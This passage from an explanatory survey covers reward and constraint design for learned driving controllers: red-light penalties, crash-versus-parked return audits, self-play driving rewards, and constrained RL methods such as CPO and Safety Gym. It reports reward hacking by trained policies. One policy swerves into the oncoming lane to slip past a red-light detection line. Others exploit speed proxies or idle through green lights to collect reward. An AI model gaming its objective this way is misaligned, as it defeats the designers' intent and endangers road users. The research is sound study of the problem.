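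Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad policies automatically. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted small network and flagged large differences. They scored the detectors by how often a bad policy looked more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. On the slip-road case, where anybody watching the simulation would have spotted the failure, two of the three detectors scored 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing. The third scored 71% there, but only 57% when the proxy had the wrong scope. The slip-road test had just 23 policies, seven of them bad, so the exact figures are uncertain.

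In the slip-road case, it would have worked better to compare average speed with the true reward across repeated runs. The two tended to move in opposite directions, which is a clear warning sign. In the other cases, the proxy and the true reward mostly rose and fell together, but some policies still exploited the proxy. This check also requires someone to measure the true reward, and designers often choose a proxy because they can't.

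### What keeps a learner behind a red light?

The CIRCLES controllers and those of Pan and colleagues drove on motorways, which have no traffic lights, so they could not run a red light, but eco-driving controllers for city streets can. Driving through a red light saves both energy and time, so no weighting of those two goals will make a car stop at an empty junction. Designers have three main ways to add another reason to stop.

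One way to make a controller respond to traffic lights is to add a signal term to its reward. Kumar and colleagues did this in their earlier controller for junctions with traffic lights, then removed the signal terms to adapt the reward for the motorway. With a signal term, the policy itself learns to respond to the light, but the term is a penalty, so whether it works depends on its size.

Another option is to treat a red light as a stationary car parked at the stop line. Whatever keeps the controller from hitting the car in front will then also keep it behind the line, so it doesn't need to handle traffic lights separately. With the CIRCLES override, a car doing 50 km/h would start braking about 100 m from the imaginary parked car, although it could stop in 32 m by braking at 3 m/s². If the policy kept commanding the car to drive on, the override would slow it more and more gently and stop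 it about 6 m short of the line.

If the light changes late and the virtual car appears when the real one is 20 m from the line, braking at 3 m/s² would leave the real car 12 m past the line, possibly in the middle of the junction. The designer therefore has to make the virtual car appear during amber, and only for cars that still have room to stop.

The last option is a fixed rule, in the simulator or in the car, that stops the car at a red light whatever the policy outputs. The city simulations of Jayawardana and colleagues presumably relied on such a rule. A fixed rule is reliable as long as it is present, but the policy may learn nothing from it. If the policy commands full acceleration at every red light and the simulator overrides it, the results look lawful, but the same policy would drive straight through in a car without the rule. The CIRCLES team handled a similar problem by penalizing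 the policy whenever the override activated, and the same penalty would work at traffic lights.

The choice matters more as traffic lights become less predictable. Many eco-driving studies assume that the car knows when the light will change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PriEco-DRL*, worked with lights that adapt to traffic, so a green may end early or a red may last longer than expected. A bus that has timed its approach can then meet a red light, with no way through that is both smooth and lawful.

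Sun and colleagues simulated electric buses on a main road in Amsterdam with three sets of lights, eight bus lines and 18 stops. The policy sets each bus's acceleration based on inputs that include the colour of the light, the time left in the current phase and a measure of how strongly the traffic on each approach is competing for green. The overall objective is a weighted sum of energy use and travel time, and the reward also accounts for comfort and safety and encourages buses to arrive on green.

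The traffic lights also help the buses. They give green to the approaches with the greatest build-up of traffic, measured in passengers instead of vehicles, so a full bus counts for more than a car. They count a bus only after it has left its last stop before the junction, because otherwise the light might turn green while passengers were still boarding. Changing the lights this way lets a bus legally save some of the energy it would save by running a red light.

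In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that the buses used less energy than under the alternatives tested, including fixed-time lights and a rule-based system that coordinated buses with signals. They attribute the saving to smoother driving and fewer unscheduled stops. Buses that arrive on green would stop less often and use less energy, but so would buses that ran red lights, so low energy use at traffic lights is not evidence that a policy obeys the law.

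Standard safety measures such as time to collision are not enough either, because they don't detect a car that runs a red light with nobody nearby. The direct test is to count how often the controlled vehicle crosses the stop line on red. If a fixed rule normally prevents this, researchers also need to count how often the rule overrode the policy, or run the policy in simulation with the rule switched off.

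## How large must the penalty for a violation be?

A penalty for running red lights works only while it exceeds what the car gains by driving on. Designers can choose its size by setting the penalty for each outcome in proportion to the harm or expense it causes people. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) argue that a penalty for using fuel could discourage a car from accelerating to get clear of a collision. But if the penalty is weighted correctly, it should hardly affect how often the car crashes, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel.

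They also suggest expressing every term in money, which makes the claim easy to check. The U.S. Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, a figure for weighing small risks of death against costs, at $11.6 million in 2020. At $4.07 a gallon, $11.6 million buys about 11 million litres of petrol. A car that saved one litre every 100 km would take about a billion kilometres to save that much.

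The argument applies only to terms that measure something people want, such as a cheaper trip. Many driving rewards also include *reward shaping*, points added or deducted as hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. A designer might deduct points for changing lanes because steady driving is usually good. That deduction also discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Trading some fuel for some time can leave people better off overall, but fewer lane changes don't benefit anyone in themselves.

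### A crash can score higher than staying parked

In work first published in 2021, Knox and colleagues also tested whether the weights in published rewards were close to the right size. From the 19 papers, most of which came from leading robotics and machine learning venues, they picked ten for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return from three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. In seven of the nine, the trip that ended in a crash had a higher estimated return than staying parked.

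*Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) uses a reward function for driving through a simulated roundabout. At 5 metres per second, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second, and it loses 10 points for a collision. The penalty therefore equals the reward for two tenths of a second of good driving. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,225 for a trip without a collision, 601.5 for a trip that ends in a crash and −50 for staying put until time runs out, so crashing scores higher than not moving.

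The car scores −50 for doing nothing because the reward also deducts a point for every second that passes. If a fixed obstacle blocks the road, waiting ten seconds loses as many points as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car in this situation may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

Under this reward, a trip without a crash still scores higher than one with a crash, so training discourages avoidable crashes. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely, such as in thick fog. A car that follows this reward will set out even if it is certain to crash halfway, when a sensible person would stay at home.

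### The indifference point

The other two rewards scored the crash below staying parked, which leaves open how many crashes they would accept in exchange for successful trips. Knox and colleagues answer this with an *indifference point*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, then at the indifference point:

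p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips for each crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

Suppose a successful 10 km trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash scores −1,000 and happens halfway through a trip. Ten successful trips offset one crash, so the car's average score is zero if it crashes once every 10.5 trip lengths, or 105 km. Driving scores better than staying parked only if the car crashes less often than that. To move the threshold to 2,000 km, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 20,000 points.

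The two rewards that passed the first test did badly on this one. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross junctions with a poor view. Their reward favours driving if the car completes at least five crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so the threshold is 0.11 km per collision. The stricter reward, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, requires about 25 successful trips per crash. Each trip is 40 m, so the threshold is 1.02 km per collision.

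For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. They took American figures for police-reported collisions in that age group and multiplied the risk by 37 to account for drunkenness, which gives about one collision every 2,000 km. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would count as acceptable.

The comparison is a little unfair because the simulated trips consist almost entirely of junctions, bends and pedestrians, while a teenager's average includes long stretches of empty road. Also, one of the seven rewards that favoured crashing came from a racing game. But harder driving conditions are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000, so the audit is good evidence that designers had set collision penalties far too low for real roads. It does not show how often the trained cars crashed, because a policy can drive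 much better than its reward requires.

### Pricing a red light

Even a correct collision penalty does not make a car obey the law. At American petrol prices, the fuel for one stop from 50 km/h costs about 2 cents. Suppose the designer sets the collision penalty at $1 million. If cross traffic makes the risk of a collision one in a million, the expected penalty for running a red light is $1, so the car stops. If the crossing is empty and the risk is one in 100 million, the expected penalty is 1 cent, which is less than the fuel saved, so the car runs the light. It does so whenever the risk is below one in 50 million.

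On these figures, driving through causes less expected harm than the fuel is worth, so the designer has not underpriced anything. To make the car stop, the reward must include a separate penalty for breaking the rule. The table shows how large that penalty must be if waiting time is valued at $20 an hour.

| Situation | Gain from driving through | Expected cost | Choice that scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
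| Some cross traffic, no fine | 2¢ | 100¢ | Stop |
| Empty crossing, no fine | 2¢ | 1¢ | Drive through |
| Empty crossing, 10¢ fine | 2¢ | 11¢ | Stop |
| The same, with a 60-second wait | 35¢ | 11¢ | Drive through |
| Empty crossing, $1 fine, 60-second wait | 35¢ | 101¢ | Stop |
| The same, with a 4-minute wait | 135¢ | 101¢ | Drive through |

A 10-cent fine is five times the value of the fuel saved, but it no longer deters the violation if the reward also counts a minute of a passenger's time. With two passengers, the value of the time saved doubles. The fine therefore has to account for gains other than fuel.

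Knox and colleagues consider charging the car whatever penalties the law would impose. The difficulties they see include how to add fines to time lost in court or prison, how to count the cost to the police, and how to encode the laws of every region. Enforcement is another problem. If a ticket costs $100 and the police catch one offence in a thousand, the expected penalty is 10 cents, which is too little to deter the car from breaking the law to avoid a one-minute wait.

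The designer can instead deduct the full $100 every time the car runs a red light. That outweighs five hours of waiting for one passenger, which is longer than any working traffic light stays red. The fine would be enough for almost every ordinary red light, so the argument against penalties is weaker here than it may seem. The policy can also learn more easily from a frequent fine than from a rare collision. At a risk of one in a million, it would have to run the light a million times, on average, to crash once, but it would be fined every time.

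A fine of $1 million for running a red light would be too large, because it would deter the car even when running the light is safer. Suppose a lorry with failing brakes is coming up behind a car at a red light. The car can avoid a collision by rolling forward into the empty junction, but if it stays, there is a 50% chance of a collision costing $1 million. Staying therefore has an expected cost of $500,000, so a car facing a $100 fine moves, while a car facing a $1 million fine stays and risks the collision. The larger fine also keeps the car waiting when a signal is stuck on red or a police officer waves traffic through.

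A huge fine also magnifies the effect of slight uncertainty about what the car sees. If a light looks green but has a one in 10,000 chance of being red, the $100 fine adds an expected cost of 1 cent and the $1 million fine adds $100. A car facing the larger fine would stop at green lights whenever it detected a small chance that they were red. A better camera would reduce the uncertainty without changing the fine. The designer can exclude cases such as obeying a police officer from the definition of a violation, but somebody has to think of these exceptions in advance.

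### When a heavy penalty teaches the car to stay parked

Large penalties cause a further problem during training, because a learner crashes a lot at first. Suppose the crash penalty in the earlier example is raised to 20,000 points and the untrained car crashes on one trip in ten. Its average return per trip is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,910. Staying parked scores 0, so the car may learn to stay parked. If it does, it collects no more driving experience and never becomes good enough to average more than 0 by driving.

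Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously but reject the usual response of leaving the penalty low. A penalty of 500 points would give the same beginner an average of +40 per trip and get it moving, but once the car has improved, the same penalty would allow far too many crashes. They suggest starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, so that the finished policy has to satisfy the full penalty.

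A good starting policy also helps. Most current systems begin by imitating human drivers, and a car trained this way may crash rarely enough that driving has a higher expected reward than not driving, even under the full penalty. Knox and colleagues did not test raising the penalty gradually, and listed a demonstration as future work. The designer must also decide how quickly to raise the penalty, though some constrained learning methods adjust such weights automatically.

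### Tuning by trial and error

In practice, designers have mostly chosen the weights by trial and error. In the audit, all eight research teams that described how they arrived at their rewards used this method. They wrote the reward as a sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and retrained until they were satisfied.

This can hide a bad exchange rate instead of correcting it. A penalty that makes a simulated car stop at 20-second red lights may look correct until the car meets a 90-second one. Knox and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the learning algorithm and on how long the designer trains each version. They suspect that designers usually train the final version for longer than the trial versions, which gives the policy more time to find behaviour that the shorter runs missed.

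They accept some tuning. A designer may freely adjust shaping terms that are separate from the true reward. Watching a policy can also reveal that the designer forgot something. The CIRCLES engineers, for example, added a penalty for large gaps after their simulated cars had kept the largest gap allowed. This was trial and error, but it also corrected the team's account of what they wanted. Raising a red-light penalty until one simulated car happens to stop is harder to defend, because the size of the penalty then depends on that simulator's traffic lights.

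Poor documentation makes the problem harder to spot. Only one of the ten papers in the close study fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the events that ended a run. All four affect the effective size of a penalty. For instance, a penalty of 0.1 points per step adds up to ten times as much per minute if the simulator takes ten steps a second instead of one.

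*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documenting a system in a Reward Report, which is updated over time and records what the system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and how they changed it after seeing the system in use. The paper's examples include Project Flow, a research project on traffic control. For the fuel-saving car, a report could record that the fine started at 10 cents and rose to $1 after cars had run long red lights. The report would not guarantee that the fine was correct, but someone other than the designer could use it to work out that a four-minute wait would still outweigh the $1 fine.

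In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no complete method for validating driving rewards. The closest was Knox and colleagues' set of eight manual checks, which includes the crash comparison and the indifference point. The crash comparison takes a few minutes with a calculator. But another check is whether the reward encourages any undesired behaviour, and Abouelazm and colleagues consider that impractical to verify by hand for a task as complex as driving.

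### Stricter results from lenient rewards

Since then, researchers have trained driving policies on far more simulated experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the moving road users, so the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and uses no recordings of human drivers.

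The Gigaflow reward gives points for reaching goals and for keeping straight and central in the lane. It deducts points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration or jerk. The team randomised the weights for each simulated driver and gave them to the network as an input. Some drivers therefore behave cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Training with this mix prepares the policy for bad drivers. The team can also change the trained policy's driving style, including how law-abiding it is, by changing the input weights instead of retraining it.

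In long simulated drives, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents, far more than any of the older rewards required, although the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. Only collisions and departures from the road counted as incidents, so the figure does not measure whether the policy stopped at red lights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, which differ widely in how they penalise running a red light. In CARLA, the penalty is almost as large as the one for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for it. Because nuPlan's score penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, a car can raise its score by running a red light, so a good score is not evidence that a policy stops at them.

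Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it on a real car. Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and at the speed limit the car reaches one about every five seconds. The penalty for running a red light is between 0 and 1 point in training, and 1 point in the tests. If the policy hardly discounts later rewards, it could lose more than the full penalty by delaying its waypoints for more than about 20 seconds at a red light. The full penalty was large enough in training, where no light kept the same colour for more than ten seconds, but it might not be at a real junction.

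The policies did run red lights in CARLA, but mostly for other reasons. The researchers watched 110 violations by their Transformer policy, one of two network designs they tried, and estimate that in about 84% of them the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA counted these as violations because the car had not yet fully entered the junction. The researchers' own simulator would not have penalised these crossings.

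The remaining 16% were reward hacking. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and deducted points when the car touched it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car avoided the penalty by swinging into that lane and driving round the end of the line. A larger penalty would not have helped, because the simulator never registered a violation. This is direct evidence, from a simulation, that a policy can learn to avoid a traffic-law penalty by driving more dangerously.

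Their stop-sign results resemble the empty crossing in the pricing example. The Tartu map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so the team chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. In CARLA, where stop signs do require a stop, the policies stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the junction had no other vehicles, or none that the car had to deal with. In another 24%, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty had taught the policies to give way most of the time, but they had not been trained to stop at an empty junction.

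The Tartu policies were much weaker than Gigaflow's overall. On one set of CARLA routes, they scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93 and committed hardly any red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues find this puzzling because, as far as they can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights similarly. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so the loophole may not affect every system with a similar reward.

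### Ending the run instead of charging a fine

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, took a different approach to violations. Their reward at each step is:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car has just completed, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. Colliding or running a red light ends the run and deducts T, which is only 1 point.

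A penalty of only 1 point is effective because a violation also ends the run. A car that runs a red light halfway along the route loses the 50 points it could still have earned, and it can't benefit from the time it saved. As long as the light will eventually change, waiting scores higher than driving through, however long the red lasts. The factors discourage speeding in a similar way. The car covers the same route at any speed, so going too fast reduces the points it earns for each stretch, with only a small advantage from collecting them sooner.

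Jaeger and colleagues contrast this with an older system, Roach, which rewarded the car at every moment for driving at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so the car earned reward by standing still. This was meant to make the car obey the light, but some policies also learned to wait through the short green phases, obstructing traffic, so that they could earn more reward at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down when they approached a green light.

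CaRL did much better in CARLA than the earlier reward-trained systems. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions, was 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios. Part of CaRL's advantage came from training on 30 times as much data as earlier work, which its simpler reward made possible. When each training update averaged over four times as many samples, the policy trained with Roach's reward hardly learned to drive, and its score fell from 34 to 2. With CaRL's reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

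CaRL's reward still fails the test that seven of the older rewards failed, because a car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that an untrained policy would not be penalised for setting off. They did not raise it later, although Knox and colleagues had recommended doing so.

The low value matters when the road ahead is blocked. Suppose a broken-down lorry stops the car halfway, and squeezing past has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of a collision. Trying is worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 points on average, while waiting behind a lorry that never moves is worth nothing. Ending the run after a violation therefore gives the car a strong reason to stop at a light that will change, but much less reason to wait behind an obstacle that won't move.

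Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler reward in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*: 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. They chose it partly because detailed rewards are laborious to design and brittle. Gigaflow's reward, by their count, has nine individually tuned terms. Their own reward has no term for traffic lights. Instead, a second training term penalises the policy for departing from the actions of a network trained on recordings of human drivers.

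Adding half an hour of recorded human driving reduced the policy's collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7% in nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic. The lower rate still amounts to one collision in about 21 minutes of these scenes, in which other road users could not react to the car. The reward gives no credit for stopping at red lights, so the policy could learn this only from the recordings.

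The results below come from applying Knox and colleagues' arithmetic to the newer rewards. The figures for Sisask and colleagues assume eight waypoints, a speed of 36 km/h and the full collision penalty, and omit the smaller terms.

| Reward | Clean trip | Parked | Crash halfway | Share of trips that can end in a crash before parking scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 17% |
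| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 49 | 100% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | 0 | −1 | 67% |

By this measure, the newer rewards are more lenient than one that Knox and colleagues had criticised. Yet the trained policies crash far less often than the rate at the indifference point, because a clean trip still scores highest and the policies have had enough practice to achieve it. The indifference point is therefore a poor guide to a capable policy's ordinary driving. It is more useful for predicting what the policy will do when there is no safe way to finish the trip, and benchmark averages include few such cases.

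None of the four newer rewards penalizes fuel use, so their results don't show what effect such a penalty would have. The designer could add fuel economy to CaRL's formula as another factor, say between 0.9 and 1. Saving fuel would then be worth at most 10 points over a whole route, and running a red light would still forfeit all the points available on the rest of the route. Subtracting 1 point per millilitre of fuel would be a mistake, because the Buick from the tailgating experiment would lose 194 points on a 2 km route and earn at most 100. Running the first red light would then end the run with a 1-point penalty and prevent further fuel losses.

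## What changes when safety is a limit on learning rather than a price?

A designer who relies on a penalty has to make it large enough to outweigh every gain from breaking the rule. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on violations, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within it. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but still has to define a violation and choose the limit.

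### The case for a separate limit

The argument for constraints began with the dangers of training. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that a learner has to try actions whose effects it can't predict, and that outside a simulator some of these actions wreck the machine or hurt people. Engineers can often hard-code responses to known dangers, such as making a learning robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The agenda predicted that hard-coding would fail once there were too many possible accidents to list in advance. One alternative it described was to keep separate functions for safety and performance, and to obey limits on the safety function with high probability.

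Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to specify safety. They argue that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and that even a penalty that makes the finished policy safe enough doesn't keep the learner safe during training. Safety during training matters less while cars train in simulators, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that self-driving companies advertise that they refine their software with data from cars already on the road.

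Ray and colleagues add that most safety requirements have a point beyond which further improvement has no practical use, which a threshold expresses better than a weight. They also expect limits to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people stays the same whatever the robot is building. For the fuel-saving car, if petrol becomes more expensive or red lights last longer, the penalty for running a light has to rise, but the permitted number of violations can stay the same. The car still needs retraining, because it learned its policy under the old conditions.

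### Which demands should be limits?

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) asked which of a car's obligations should be penalties and which should be constraints. They were writing about controllers that calculate the best path as they drive, not learned policies, but the choice is the same for both. A basic steering controller minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for straying from the intended path and one for turning the wheel sharply. A designer could add collisions to the sum and penalise them a million times as heavily. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because such uneven weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme steering commands. Treating a collision as another penalty also hides the fact that no amount of smooth steering justifies hitting a pedestrian. With a constraint, the controller chooses only among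 paths that avoid other road users, as long as such a path exists.

They would penalize violations of most traffic laws rather than prohibit them. Drivers already weigh the law against other aims when they roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit slightly or cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. In one of the simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. If crossing the line is only penalized, the car can pass when there is no oncoming traffic.

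The blocked lane is a good argument for letting a car cross a line when it would otherwise never arrive. A red light normally changes, so the same argument gives little support for letting a car weigh running one against other rewards, such as saving fuel. Drivers often bend rules, but that doesn't show that a car should, though Gerdes and Thornton are probably right that a rigidly lawful car would annoy people.

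Even the collision constraints become penalties in an emergency. When every available path leads to a collision, the calculation has no solution, but the car still has to act. The usual remedy is a *soft constraint*, which is enforced whenever possible and otherwise replaced by a very large penalty. Gerdes and Thornton would set the highest penalty for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, a lower one for other vehicles, and the lowest for other objects.

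### What an average limit permits

For a learned policy, the standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected return. J_C is its expected total cost, which the learner counts separately from the reward, and d is the limit on J_C. For red lights, the cost is 1 each time the car enters a junction on red and 0 otherwise. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

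J_C is an average, so a limit of 0.01 entries per trip allows 1,000 entries in 100,000 trips. Suppose the 1,500 kg petrol car makes 100,000 trips and meets one red light on each. Of these lights, 20,000 are on 100 km/h roads, where not stopping saves 72 ml of fuel, and 80,000 are on 50 km/h roads, where it saves 18 ml. Running every light would save 2,880 litres. The best policy within the limit runs 1,000 lights, all on the 100 km/h roads, and saves 72 litres. Every entry counts the same towards the limit, so the policy breaks the rule where it saves most fuel, which is also where a crash would do most harm.

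The designer could count an entry on a fast road as several violations, but would then have to estimate how much worse such an entry is. Fines were hard to set because they required the same kind of judgement.

In this example, a limit of zero would be better. The limit of 0.01 already gives up 97.5% of the possible fuel saving, and a complete ban would add only 0.72 ml of fuel per trip. A limit of zero would not work for collisions, because a moving car always has some risk of one.

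### How training finds the price

The most common way to train under a limit is the *Lagrangian method*. It combines the reward and the cost into one score:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty per violation, like the fines in the pricing example, except that the algorithm sets it. The policy trains for a while with the current λ. The algorithm then counts the violations and updates the penalty:

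new λ = λ + α·(J_C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The penalty λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size α controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose that in the fuel example λ starts at 0, α is 100 ml, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current penalty:

| Round | Penalty per entry | Best policy | Entries per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
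| 1 | 0 ml | Run every red light | 1 |
| 2 | 99 ml | Stop at every light | 0 |
| 3 | 98 ml | Stop at every light | 0 |
| 30 | 71 ml | Run every red light on fast roads | 0.2 |
| 31 | 90 ml | Stop at every light | 0 |
| 50 | 71 ml | Run every red light on fast roads | 0.2 |

After round 30, the pattern repeats every 20 rounds. The policy stops at every light for 19 rounds while the penalty drifts down, then runs all the fast ones for one round. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.01 entries per trip, but no individual policy is at the limit. If the engineers stop training right after the round in which the policy runs the lights, they get a policy with 20 times the permitted number of violations.

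Real training changes the policy in smaller steps, so it tends to swing less sharply. But *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) found that a method of this kind often over- or under-corrected. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, when its violations rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. In tests with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

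### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, including the early ones. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), makes many small changes to the policy. For each change it:

1. runs the current policy and records its rewards and costs;
2. estimates how small changes to the network would affect each of them;
3. picks the change that should raise the reward most, among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and alter the policy's behaviour only slightly;
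4. checks the new policy against the recorded data, and shrinks the change if it fails.

If the policy is already over the limit and no small change would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward for that step and only moves the policy back toward the limit. CPO also uses multipliers, but it calculates them from scratch at each step, so they can't lag behind the robot's new abilities.

The tests used simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone, and in another it collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the robots close to the safety limit throughout, while results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the size of the penalty. The four-legged robot running in a circle ignored the safe zone when the penalty weight was 1, and stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. A designer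 tuning the weight by hand would have had to find a value between those two.

CPO comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is a loose one. After any step, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in behaviour, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can change expected future costs in the worst situation. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 times ε. Even if ε is 0.001, the guarantee allows 1.4 more violations than the limit, which is too loose to tell us much when the limit is 0.01. The evidence that CPO keeps to its limits therefore comes from the experiments.

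### Safety Gym

Those experimental results did not hold up well on harder tasks. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a shared set of simulated environments for testing constrained learning. A robot must reach a target, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes every run. One of the three robots is a simple wheeled car, but the tasks involve no roads or traffic.

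Ray and colleagues used it to compare CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, both with and without a Lagrangian penalty. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. The results below are averages over 18 environments, relative to PPO without a limit:

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no limit | 109% | 113% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |
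| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33% | 2% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24% | 3% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but earned at most a third of the reward. CPO earned far more but still had well over half of the excess violations, which contradicts the earlier finding that CPO enforced limits better than the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues used as a safety margin. This omission may explain part of the difference, although CPO came close to its limit without the predictor in the original tests.

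Reward fell most in crowded environments. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty got 51% of the baseline reward where obstacles were sparse and 15% where they were dense. The four-legged robot learned to move well without a limit, but with PPO and a Lagrangian penalty it got no reward. This resembles the car that learns to stay parked because the crash penalty is too high for a beginner, so letting an algorithm set the penalty evidently doesn't prevent this problem.

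A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 also permits a lot of harm during training. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a learner that kept exactly to the limit throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a learner using ordinary methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Their benchmark supports training under a limit much better in simulation than on a road.

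They tuned each algorithm by hand and ran each test only three times, and they warn that the figures don't show the best each method could do. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a newer method that improves the reward, then projects the policy back within the limit. It reports that the method matched or beat earlier ones on reward and compliance in all its tests. *GUARD* (2023) is a broader benchmark built partly on Safety Gym.

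### Averages, bad trips and single steps

Ray and colleagues mention three alternatives for a designer who doesn't want to limit the average cost. The first limits the probability that the total cost of a trip exceeds some value. The second limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of trips. The third sets a limit in every situation the car may face.

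A policy can meet one of these limits and break another. Suppose policy A runs one red light on one trip in 100, while policy B runs ten red lights on one trip in 1,000, perhaps when a passenger is late for a flight. Both run an average of 0.01 red lights per trip.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.01 entries per trip | Passes | Passes |
| At most 0.5% of trips with any entry | Fails | Passes |
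| Average of at most 2 entries over the worst 0.1% of trips | Passes | Fails |
| No entry at any red light | Fails | Fails |

Under the second limit, a car that has run one light has no incentive to avoid further violations, because the trip already counts as a bad one. The third limit restricts reckless trips but allows frequent single offences.

Stricter limits usually save less fuel. In the earlier example, the average limit saved 72 litres over 100,000 trips. If the car may run any given red light with a probability of at most 1%, it still averages 0.01 entries per trip, but it can no longer commit all its violations on the fast roads. It runs 200 lights there and 800 on the slower roads, which saves 28.8 litres. A ban at every light saves nothing compared with stopping each time, though the car can still save fuel by arriving on green.

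Safety limits also differ in how much data they need. If a policy completes 300 independent trips without running a light, we can be about 95% confident that it runs lights on fewer than 1% of trips. Showing with the same confidence that collisions happen on fewer than one trip in a million takes about 3 million independent trips without a collision. A limit on the worst 0.1% of trips is harder to learn than a limit on the average, because only one trip in 1,000 contributes to the estimate.

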